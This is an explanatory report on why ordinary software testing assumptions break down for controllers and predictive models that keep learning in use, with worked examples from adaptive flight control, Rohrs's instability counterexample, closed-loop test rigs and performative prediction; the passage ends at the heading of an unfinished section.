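# Why isolation, reproducibility and traceability fail when testing AI that learns inside a decision loop

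## Three assumptions behind ordinary testing, and what a learning controller changes

Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Engineers test aircraft software, medical devices and factory machines before anyone depends on them, and the results are useful because the system that goes into use is the same one that passed. Some AI systems change their own behaviour during use, according to how their earlier decisions turned out. They become slightly different from the systems that were tested, so the test results are a less reliable guide to what they will do. Examples include an autopilot that re-estimates how a damaged wing responds to its commands and a recommendation service that adjusts its choices after every click.

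How much this matters depends on how the system learns and what it controls. An autopilot that revises thousands of numbers in flight poses a much larger problem than a heating controller that tunes a single number.

### What a test consists of

The system under test is the part the tester means to judge, and everything else counts as its surroundings. The tester supplies an input and compares what happens with an expected result, which is the behaviour the tester has decided in advance to accept as correct. Without an expected result, the tester does not strictly have a test. *Release Notes* (2022), which update the glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), include the expected result in the definition of a single test step, along with the input and the action.

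A regression test is an old test that a team reruns after changing the software, to check whether something that used to work has stopped working. The board's earlier *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing Release Notes* (2019) relates it to "change-related testing", which is triggered by a modification to the system. This trigger is a problem for a system that learns, because its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to modify it.

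Verification checks a system against its written requirements, while validation checks whether it behaves well in the setting where people will use it. A lift door that reopens within half a second, as its specification requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if half a second is long enough to trap a hand. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for spacecraft that adapt to what they find, draws the same distinction and gives validation more weight for adaptive systems, because their behaviour emerges from interactions that the requirements may not cover.

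### Where the three assumptions appear

Ordinary testing assumes isolation, reproducibility and traceability. These assumptions appear in different documents for different reasons, and no single standard groups them. This report groups them only for convenience, to show what learning disrupts.

Isolation is the assumption that a tester can judge the system under test apart from its surroundings. A unit test relies on it when it runs one piece of a program alone, with simple stand-ins for whatever that piece would normally call. A bench test also relies on it when engineers put a flight computer on a table and feed it simulated sensor signals. Rushby describes how this works for conventional flight control in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, slides from the research institute SRI International. Engineers use a mathematical model of the aircraft to design the controller and verify that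 it is stable. Then they show that the controller has enough margin to cope with what the model leaves out, such as dents, dirt, paint and how the load is placed.

Testing a system in isolation still means accounting for its surroundings. In formal verification, engineers model the surroundings explicitly and prove properties mathematically. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes this task as $E, M \models P$, where $E$ is the environment, $M$ the system and $P$ the property, and notes that for a control system, $E$ may be the model that closes the control loop. The method requires a clear boundary between $E$ and $M$. The classic successes cited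 in the 2017 paper, device drivers and the protocols that keep processor caches consistent, had such a boundary.

Reproducibility is the assumption that a tester can repeat a test under the same conditions and get the same result. Regression testing depends on it. If a test that passed yesterday fails today, the team blames today's change, but that inference holds only if nothing else changed. The assumption is reasonable for most traditional software because, as Wing observes, engineers can largely describe such systems as deterministic state machines, in which the current state and the input determine what happens next.

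Traceability is the assumption that an engineer can link behaviour back to requirements, code, data and earlier events. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, calls for links in both directions between each requirement and its code and tests. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a matrix that linked each high-level requirement to the low-level requirements that carried it out. The developers revised the matrix whenever verification led them to refine the design.

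Traceability also depends partly on reproducibility. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series on autonomous systems, notes that determinism helps engineers trace the root cause of a failure. If they cannot reproduce the failure, they have to work from the records alone.

All three assumptions depend on the software staying the same, a premise so ordinary that standards seldom state it. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a NASA contractor report, finds an "underlying assumption of non-adaptive software" in the way DO-178C and its predecessor DO-178B test code against requirements. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says more broadly that safety assurance presumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins.

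### The loop in three equations

A controller chooses actions from observations. The plant is whatever the controller acts on, such as an aircraft, a machine or a group of users. The controller and the plant form a decision loop, in which each action changes the plant and the changed plant supplies the next observation. Three equations describe the loop when the controller learns.

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t)$$

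$$a_t = \pi(o_t, \theta_t)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, r_t)$$

The plant equation gives the plant's next state $x_{t+1}$ from its present state $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and a disturbance $w_t$, such as a gust of wind. The action equation gives the action from the observation $o_t$ and the learned state $\theta_t$, which is everything in the controller that experience has changed, including network weights, estimates and stored memory. The update equation gives the next learned state from the old one and the latest result $r_t$, which is what the controller observed after it acted. The update rule $U$ usually stays fixed while the learned state changes.

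A frozen controller has no update equation, so its $\theta$ is constant and a test of $\pi$ with that $\theta$ describes the controller that people will later use. When the controller has an update equation, $\theta$ can change after the test, so the result describes the controller only as it was when tested.

A toy heating controller illustrates the difference. The room loses 2 degrees an hour, and the controller aims for 20 °C. To decide how much heat to order, it divides the warming it needs by $\theta$, its estimate of how many degrees one unit of heat adds, which starts at 1. At 18 °C it needs 4 degrees of warming (2 to reach the target and 2 to cover the loss), so it orders 4 units. An hour later it calculates how many degrees each unit seems to have added and moves $\theta$ halfway towards that figure. In this example, one unit really adds 2 degrees in a small room and 1 degree in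 a large one, and an open window increases the hourly loss by 2 degrees. The table shows what the controller orders the next time it reads 18 °C.

| First hour of use | Learned state afterwards | Heat ordered at 18 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Controller frozen, any room | 1.00 | 4.00 units |
| Small room, window closed | 1.50 | 2.67 units |
| Small room, window open | 1.25 | 3.20 units |
| Large room, window closed | 1.00 | 4.00 units |

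The same software has become a different controller in each of the two rooms, which undermines isolation. Reproducibility suffers too, because opening a window in the small room during the first hour changes how the controller later responds to an identical reading. An engineer who wants to know why the heater called for 3.20 units will find the same line of code behind every row. The cause is a draught that ended an hour earlier, which even a complete trace from behaviour to code leaves out.

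No row shows a malfunction, either. A regression test that expects 4.00 units would fail after an hour in the small room with the window closed, although nobody touched the code and the controller had improved. In that room, 4 units raise the temperature to 24 °C, and 2.67 units raise it to about 21.3 °C. The frozen controller passes the same test every time and keeps overheating the room. Resetting $\theta$ to 1 before each test would restore the expected 4.00, but the result would then describe only the heater's first hour.

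Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same difficulty in flight control, where it is hard to establish what output a test should expect once learning has changed the system's exact state. Engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history. Even when designers confine the learned parameters to a set range, that range contains infinitely many values, so engineers cannot test them all.

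The update equation also adds a component that can go wrong. Rushby's diagrams show an adaptation mechanism beside the controller, and he warns that the two now share the control task and could interfere with each other. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, write a similar loop in continuous time and caution that an arbitrary rule for adapting the parameters does not guarantee stability. They add that in a large nonlinear system, more than one set of parameters may bring the prediction error to zero. Two units that have performed equally well so far could therefore hold different learned states, and might behave differently under the next unfamiliar condition.

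### How systems rank by the way they learn

"AI that learns" covers systems that pose very different problems for a tester. We can roughly rank these systems by how long a test result remains true of the system in use.

1. Frozen systems. A neural network may have learned a great deal in training, but its learned state stays put in service. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI". Autopilots with gain scheduling belong here too, although their behaviour shifts with speed and altitude, because they only look up settings that engineers chose beforehand. Rushby counts as many as 30 such sets on one aircraft, each of which needs certification. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their analysis because the standard methods already handle it.
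2. Systems that developers update in batches. The developers collect data from service, retrain and release a new version, which stays frozen until the next release. Under the FAA's approach every version goes through safety assurance, and the time that takes limits how often a new one can appear.
3. Systems that adapt through stored memory. The weights stay fixed, but the system saves notes or records and consults them later, as some language-model products do. A tester can empty the memory and recover the original system. Users, though, work with the version whose memory is full.
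4. Systems that update at every step. The update equation runs on each turn of the loop. Since nobody can qualify each version separately, the FAA concludes that assurance has to address the learning itself, and it treats such systems as a research topic.

The boundaries in this ranking are loose. Wilkinson and colleagues based their analysis on a flight controller that revises its parameters from its measured response but applies the new values only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command or a detected fault. This falls somewhere between batch updates and updates at every step. The ranking also measures how often a system changes but gives little indication of how much. A controller that adjusts one number a hundred times a second within tight limits may change less than a product whose developers replace the whole model overnight. Formal guidance remains unsettled even for the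 easier end of the scale. According to *GURU* (2026), the aerospace bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing their joint process standard for learned components.

### Two confusions to avoid

Learning and randomness are different problems for testing, though people often treat them as one, presumably because both make a system give different answers to the same question. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, points out that a fixed language model can answer identical inputs differently because it samples its words from probabilities. This makes a test that expects one exact answer unreliable. But the probabilities stay constant as long as the model and its settings do, so a tester can run the question a thousand times, count the failures and expect roughly the same failure rate tomorrow under the same conditions.

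The toy heater is the opposite case. It contains no randomness, so an identical history would always give an identical answer, yet its response to 18 °C drifts as its history grows. Averaging over many runs deals with randomness but not with this drift, because the response being averaged keeps changing. Wilkinson and colleagues dropped the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" from most of their study after finding that an adaptive system may be either.

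Isolation in testing means that a verdict on the controller still holds when its surroundings change. This is separate from sandboxing, which stops software from reaching files, networks or machines outside a barrier. The heater could run inside a perfect sandbox with a simulated room and would still learn from that room, so a verdict reached there might not hold in another. A fixed lookup table with an open internet connection might be easy to judge on its own but badly contained.

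### Failure by degrees

Each of the three assumptions holds to a degree in a given system, and conventional engineering has always tolerated small violations. Rushby's dents and dirt breach isolation, but the design margins absorb their effects. Multithreaded programs can breach reproducibility by ordering their internal steps differently on each run. Wilkinson and colleagues note that engineers can still treat such a program as deterministic if the design accounts for the timing and the whole computation finishes before its deadline.

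Learning controllers vary along the same scale. If the heater's designer allowed $\theta$ to move only between 0.9 and 1.1, the order at 18 °C would always lie between about 3.6 and 4.4 units. A tester could check both ends and be fairly confident about the values between them, because the formula behaves predictably over that range. It is harder to infer how a neural network will behave between tested parameter values.

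Evidence can also become invalid before a system starts to behave badly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for physical machines that contain learned components, gives the example of a change in the incoming data. The machine still operates safely for now, but the change undermines the measurements used to justify an alarm threshold, so there is no longer a reason to trust the alarm.

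The FAA concedes that even a neural network with frozen weights breaks traceability from requirements to implementation, because nobody can link thousands of weights to the requirements above them. Its developers can still say which weights were on board, which data produced them and which tests they passed. Once the update equation changes the weights in service, the weights on board may match no version that anyone tested, and the data that produced them include the controller's own earlier decisions.

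## Isolation: why a controller's behaviour depends on what it controls

After its first hour, the toy heater had different learned states in different rooms, but it stayed under control in all of them. Other learning controllers can settle with one plant and go out of control with another, even when the code is the same, so judging the code alone may be of little use.

### One update rule, two plants

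Suppose a plant's output is $b$ times the action plus some noise $w$, and the controller should bring the output to 1. The action is a single learned number, $\theta$. After each step the controller compares the output with the target and corrects $\theta$ by a fraction of the difference:

$$y_t = b\,\theta_t + w_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma\,(1 - y_t)$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. The right value of $\theta$ is $1/b$, so we can write the error in $\theta$ as $e_t = \theta_t - 1/b$. Leaving the noise aside, $1 - y_t$ equals $-b\,e_t$, which gives

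$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma b)\,e_t$$

Every step multiplies the error by $1 - \gamma b$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\gamma b$ must lie between 0 and 2. Noise keeps $\theta$ fluctuating around its fixed point but does not change this condition.

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a starting value of $\theta = 0$, the same rule produces these outputs on two plants:

| Step | Output when $b = 2$ | Output when $b = 9$ |
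|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −1.44 |

When $b = 2$, the factor is 0.5, so each step halves the error. When $b = 9$, the factor is −1.25, so each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. After 20 corrections, the output is about −86. If $b$ is negative, as when a valve is fitted backwards, every correction pushes the output the wrong way, so it also diverges.

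Nobody can say whether this rule converges without knowing $b$. Convergence is a property of the pair, controller and plant together. Freezing the controller doesn't remove the dependence, but in this example it does limit the damage. A controller frozen at $\theta = 0.5$ is exactly right when $b = 2$ and gives 4.5 when $b = 9$, which is badly wrong but no worse an hour later. (Frozen controllers that react to what they observe can go unstable too.)

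A designer can recover some isolation by making the controller learn more slowly. If $b$ always lies between 1 and 4, then $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps $\gamma b$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and the rule settles on every plant in the range. However, the controller then takes longer to correct its error. When $b = 1$, it needs 22 steps to remove nine-tenths of the error.

That guarantee covers only plants of the assumed form. If a sensor or a pipe adds a delay, so that the output reflects the action from one step earlier, the rule settles only if $\gamma b$ lies between 0 and 1, half the previous range. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $b = 6$, $\gamma b$ is 1.5, so the rule settles without the delay but diverges with it. A tester who measured $b$ perfectly but overlooked the delay would approve a controller that fails.

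### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds the controller recorded or scripted inputs that its actions cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions determine what it observes next.

We could record the outputs from the plant with $b = 2$ and play them to a fresh copy of the toy controller. Its $\theta$ would move to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, whatever plant we meant to connect it to afterwards. The test would catch a programming mistake, such as a correction with the wrong sign, but it could not reveal the divergence at $b = 9$, because the recording does not change with $\theta$. Only a closed-loop test includes the effect of $b$ in the plant that the controller will actually control.

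In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recommend analysing and testing the whole system first, then examining the AI component in detail. Studying the component alone may miss risks that come from its interactions with everything around it.

### A network that did well offline and badly in the loop

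Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, gives a worked example of a misleading offline test. In the example, engineers train a neural network on recorded data and then connect it to a machine. Lippi distinguishes three errors, which arise at different stages.

The identification error arises while engineers collect the data. A walking robot would fall without control, so a simple baseline controller has to run during recording. Whenever a random push moves the robot, the baseline controller counteracts the movement. The recorded actions therefore correlate with the pushes, and a network trained on them partly learns the noise instead of the robot's own response.

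The action error arises when the network starts to act. Its actions take the machine into states that were rare or absent in the recording. For small deviations, Lippi approximates the resulting shift in the machine's state as

$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1} \Lambda\,\tilde\theta$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the error in the network's parameters, $\Lambda$ converts that error into a change in the next state, and $\Phi$ describes how much of a deviation remains from one step to the next. If the machine has only one state variable, $\Phi$ is a single number. The total shift is twice the change made at each step when $\Phi$ is 0.5 and ten times that change when $\Phi$ is 0.9, so the same network error shifts the state five times as far in the second case.

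The tracking error, which in the theory is the gap between the network's current parameters and the best ones, arises if the network goes on learning in use. The best parameters depend on the states that the machine visits, and those states keep shifting, so the best parameters keep changing too. In the experiment, Lippi measures the effect of this error as the mean squared difference between the machine's position and the position it should have.

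Lippi also derives a limit on how fast the network may learn:

$$\lambda_{\max}(\Gamma) < \frac{2}{L_\theta}$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ holds the learning rates, and $\lambda_{\max}(\Gamma)$ is the largest rate in any direction. $L_\theta$ bounds how sharply the correction changes with the parameters. In the toy example, a unit change in $\theta$ changes the correction by $b$, so $L_\theta = b$ and the condition becomes $\gamma < 2/b$, as before. This limit is also a property of the pair, because $L_\theta$ depends on how the machine responds.

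The derivation assumes that a baseline controller stays on and makes the machine settle much faster than the network learns. Lippi concedes that nobody can practically compute $L_\theta$ during operation, or check the assumptions across the whole range of the simulated plant. The experiment instead uses a rule of thumb, capping the size of each gradient (the quantity used to update the network's weights). The experiment therefore supports the general advice to bound the learning speed, but doesn't test the formula.

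The simulated plant is a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system that here stands for one joint of a wearable robot:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.15\,x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

The joint's angle is $x$, the control is $u$ and the noise is $w$. The coefficient 1.05 means the joint drifts away from zero if nothing holds it. The cubic term adds a push that grows quickly with the angle. Lippi first had the baseline controller swing the joint by 0.3 radians each way and recorded 150 samples. At that angle the cubic term contributes about 0.004, against 0.315 from the linear term, so it barely affects the recording. A small network trained on these data reached a mean squared error of 0.0001.

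Lippi then froze the network, left the baseline controller running beside it and commanded the joint to follow much larger swings. The system diverged in 64 of 100 trials, and the averages below cover the other 36.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error in the 36 stable trials |
|---|---|
| Baseline controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With network learning at a bounded rate | 0.0044 |
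| With network learning too slowly | 0.7096 |
| With network learning too fast | 19.3110 |

Bounded learning cut the frozen network's error by a factor of about 28. Learning too fast was far worse than not learning at all. An error of 19.31 means a typical distance of 4.4 radians from the target. The joint's stops are at 5 radians either way, so the joint probably spent much of its time close to them. The figure for slow learning is harder to interpret because its variance, about 14, is so large relative to the average that one or two very bad runs may account for most of it.

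This experiment supports learning at a controlled speed. The offline test would have led an engineer to decide against learning, because an error of 0.0001 seems to leave nothing to improve.

This result comes from only one simulated joint, though. The averages also leave out the 64 trials that diverged, which makes the frozen network look better than it was and doesn't show how bounded learning performed in those trials. Lippi also changed two things at once on deployment, since the network began to act and the swings became larger. An open-loop test with recordings of large swings might have exposed the missing cubic term.

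The same doubt applies to another comparison, in which Lippi used a method that keeps the baseline controller's noise out of the learned model. The frozen model still had an error of 0.2122 and got the size of the swings wrong by 48%. Lippi concludes that deployment alone shifts the states, but this model was also learned from small swings. A classical adaptive controller did much better, with an error of 0.0062. Control theorists can prove such controllers stable under stated assumptions, which turned out to matter a great deal.

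### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that the proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, a number that governs how the output lags and fades when the input changes quickly. No designer knows this number, because every physical machine has some fast behaviour that its model leaves out, such as slight flexing or sensor lag. Engineers call this behaviour unmodelled dynamics.

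The group simulated a plant with this response, in the notation that control engineers use for linear systems:

$$G(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The left-hand fraction is the slow response in the designer's model, and the right-hand fraction is the unmodelled part, which dies away about 15 times faster. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command, to make the plant behave like a simple reference model. The loop was stable at the initial gains.

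The system became unstable when the command oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, but not when a slightly larger command oscillated at 8 radians per second. The difference comes from the plant's lag. At the higher frequency, the output runs half a cycle behind, so each correction arrives after the error has reversed and adds to it.

Rohrs and colleagues also found a slower failure, which they called the most disconcerting part of their analysis. They held the command constant and added a small oscillating disturbance to the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but the feedback gain rose slowly until the loop became unstable.

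The cause is in the update rule, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the results. The disturbance puts the same oscillation into both. If their amplitudes are $a$ and $c$ and the phase difference between them is $\phi$, the gain follows

$$k(t) = k_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\cos(\phi)\,t + \text{(terms that stay bounded)}$$

The middle term grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. This would be harmless in the designer's model, because the slow part of the plant stays stable under any amount of negative feedback. With the fast part included, a standard stability calculation gives a limit of about 17 for a fixed gain. The gain started at 0.65, so it could drift a long way before anything looked wrong, and no analysis of the designer's model would show that there was a limit.

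The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. A disturbance one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as long to destabilise the system, and an hour-long bench test could miss the failure.

The paper's comparison with ordinary control may be its most important part for testers. In a linear loop without adaptation, disturbances do not affect whether the loop is stable, so an engineer can establish stability once, with some margin, for every input. Adaptation makes the loop nonlinear. Its stability then depends on the commands and disturbances it receives, so the weather and the wiring can affect it as well as the plant.

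### What the replies established

In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation for the drift, which he summed up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". A constant command does not contain enough information to determine two gains. Many pairs of gains produce the same steady output, so the controller can slide from one pair to another without any change in performance that would correct it. A command that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both gains. If the designer cannot choose the command, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting while the data are uninformative.

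Lippi describes the same difficulty in neural networks as an "identifiability trap" in which the better the controller holds the machine still, the less the network can learn about it.

Åström's explanation is convincing for the drift, but the remedy it gives designers needs care. Rohrs and colleagues point out in the introduction to their paper that the destabilising command at 16.1 radians per second was itself informative by the usual measure. They caution that a command must also vary strongly enough at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and that the tolerable modelling error may still be extremely small.

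Other researchers changed how the controller learns. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a condition under which slow adaptation is stable, which is related to Lippi's later speed limit. Another approach, which control theorists call projection, caps the learned gain. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded for any bounded command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's.

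This answers the counterexample only within limits. A bounded signal can still be large, so the proof doesn't guarantee accurate control. The designer also has to set the cap above the gain needed for good control and below the gain at which the fast dynamics cause trouble. In Rohrs's plant that range is wide, from about 1, based on the slow model, to about 17. To be sure of such a range in a real machine, the designer has to know something about the part that the model omits. Hussain and colleagues also analyse a plant with no outside disturbance, although the cap would stop a drifting gain whatever caused the drift.

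The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) still addresses this problem. It lists the assumptions behind the ideal proofs, including those about the length of the plant's delay and the sign of its response, the two properties that upset the toy controller above. It then presents modified update rules for plants that break the assumptions. Altın and Barton found the same weakness in adaptive iterative learning control, where a machine repeats one task and improves from one attempt to the next.

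Neural networks do not remove the difficulty either. A proof in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) holds as long as unmodelled behaviour stays within a threshold. A larger network can describe the plant more accurately, leaving less behaviour unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold. Nobody has yet worked out how the two effects balance, so using a larger network is not a reliable way to make the loop safer.

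### Widening the boundary

If a verdict on the controller alone means little, testers can move the boundary and judge the controller and plant together. Industry already does this. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, describe three kinds of closed-loop test rig that carmakers use:

- Model-in-the-loop: the controller and the plant are both simulated.
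- Hardware-in-the-loop: a physical control unit and some other real components run against a simulated plant.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a complete vehicle interacts with a simulated plant.

Kampmeier and colleagues used a hardware-in-the-loop rig to let a learning program tune a production control unit for a diesel engine. The program added small corrections to the unit's table of air settings and received penalties for soot, nitrogen oxides and errors in boost pressure. Starting from a deliberately poor table, it arrived at one close to the manufacturer's. The engineers then fixed the result as an ordinary table, so the learning ended before any customer would drive the car. The engine on the rig was a model, and a mistake in that model could have passed into the table. The engineers could check their result against the manufacturer's table, but a team working on a new engine would have no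 such table.

Closed-loop testing answers much of the objection. A simulator with $b = 9$ shows the toy controller failing within five steps. Lippi's divergence and Rohrs's instability were both found in simulations that needed little computation. Testing on real hardware also includes the actuator's lag, even if nobody thought to model it. It would include Rohrs's fast dynamics too if they belonged to a component on the rig.

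Testing a controller on a simulated vehicle can leave out physical effects that influence its behaviour. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) note that a simple vehicle model omits the tyres, the vehicle's inertia, friction and the slack in the transmission. The time between simulation steps was also uncertain, because their network did not run in strict real time. To make a more accurate model, they trained a neural network on data from a real one-tenth-scale car. A car that size saves space and money, but it has different tyres and far less mass than a car on the road.

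Design margins can absorb gaps like these for a fixed linear controller because the margin stays constant. A learning controller can use up its margin during operation, as Rohrs's gain did under a disturbance that a fixed linear controller would have tolerated. Similarly, if a simulation of the toy controller omitted the one-step delay, every plant with $b$ below 8 would pass at $\gamma = 0.25$, although the real loop diverges when $b$ is 4 or more.

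Disturbances are hard to bring inside the boundary because nobody has a complete list of them. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier report version of their paper, mention the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity as one that designers cannot shut out. A slow drift may also outlast any practical test. If the inverse-square relation holds for their system, testers who apply a disturbance ten times the expected size should see in an hour what would otherwise take about four days. But the larger disturbance might also cause failures that would never occur in service, so testers need to judge whether a failure is realistic.

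The 1983 report concluded that adaptive algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods until someone solved these problems. By 1985 the group would accept them where a known stable controller could take over, an early argument for what engineers now call a runtime monitor. Bensalem and colleagues likewise accept that developers of learned components in general cannot foresee everything in the environment. They therefore recommend using data recorded in operation to estimate how likely the system is to run without failure over, say, the next hour.

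A closed-loop test therefore supports only the claim that this controller, starting from this learned state, settled with the tested plants under the tested disturbances for the duration of the test. An engineer can extend that claim to untested plants given a reason to expect similar behaviour between the tested points, such as the condition $0 < \gamma b < 2$ in the toy example. Physics often supplies such a reason for a joint or an engine, but one is much harder to find when the plant is a group of people, who may change their habits in response to the controller.

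## Isolation: how a learner changes the people and data used to measure it

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. If the applicant does default, the prediction will look correct in the bank's records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

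Developers usually test a model by training it on part of their data and checking its predictions against the rest. This test is useful only if people behave after the model's release as they did in the data, and a performative model changes how they behave.

### Retraining on the last model's effects

Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people live with a model whose parameters are $\theta$. Developers who retrain regularly choose the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model:

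$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is one record and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model fits it.

Suppose a video service predicts that its average user will watch $\theta$ minutes a day, and queues up videos to match. Users would watch an average of 10 minutes without a queue, and each predicted minute adds $\varepsilon$ minutes of viewing, so the average is $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. The service starts with $\theta = 0$, and each retraining sets $\theta$ to the last average it observed.

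| Release | Prediction, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Viewing after release | Prediction, $\varepsilon = 1.2$ | Viewing after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 10.00 | 22.00 |
| 2 | 15.00 | 17.50 | 22.00 | 36.40 |
| 3 | 17.50 | 18.75 | 36.40 | 53.68 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 53.68 | 74.42 |

Every model in the table matches the average in its training data and is wrong once people use it. When $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first model is wrong by 5 minutes, but each retraining halves the error, and the predictions approach 20. When $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the first error is 12 minutes and each later one is a fifth larger. (Viewing would level off eventually, since a day has only 24 hours.)

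Data set aside for testing would not reveal any of this, because they also come from before the release. The two services both average 10 minutes of viewing until they release their first models. They differ in how people respond, which no one has yet observed.

### When retraining settles

The general definition of sensitivity compares the data produced by any two models:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

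$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as a heap of earth, it is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one heap into the other. In the video example, raising the prediction by one minute shifts everyone's viewing time by $\varepsilon$ minutes, so the two meanings of $\varepsilon$ agree.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

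$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. This curvature keeps the best-fitting parameters from moving far when the data change a little. The smoothness $\beta$ is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. For the squared error in the video example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the distance shrinks if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

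They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, an event never happens if the model gives it a probability of one half or more, and always happens otherwise. With each retraining, the predicted probability switches between 1 and 0, and this continues for ever. A traffic forecast might behave this way if drivers avoided every road it marked as busy.

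As with the physical plants in the previous section, convergence depends on both the learner and its surroundings. An engineer can often measure a machine's response on a bench, but $\varepsilon$ describes how a population responds to a model it may never have encountered. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover people who gradually get used to a model. And the loss of a typical neural network is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

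### A stable point may not be the best one

At a stable point, retraining returns the same model, because that model fits the data it produces. The best point, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative optimum, has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In the video example, both points are at 20, because the prediction moves the average without changing how much people differ.

They differ in a version of the paper's biased-coin example. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening to a group, and a model predicts a chance of $0.5 + \theta$. The prediction raises the true chance to $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$.

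| | Predicted chance | True chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point, $\theta = 0.25$ | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Best point, $\theta = 0.333$ | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The best point has a lower error than the stable point even though its prediction is too high. The high prediction makes the event more common, and a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict. "Best" therefore refers only to accuracy. If the event is a loan default, borrowers are worse off at the best point than at the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two points are close when $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss is well behaved.

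### Accuracy can fall because a model works

The bank's prediction helps to make itself true, but many predictions are made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that identifies people at risk of HIV so that doctors can offer them preventive drugs. If the model predicts 10 infections in a group and treatment prevents 8 of them, a later check will find only 2. The model will then appear to have overestimated the risk fivefold, and this apparent error grows with each infection it helps to prevent.

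Good accuracy after release can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical model can still accurately separate high-risk from low-risk patients after its introduction has harmed them. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast who would have benefited from it, those patients do badly and the forecast looks right.

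One remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This gives a fair estimate, but once doctors rely on the model, patients whose doctors don't see its output may receive worse care.

### Effects in the field

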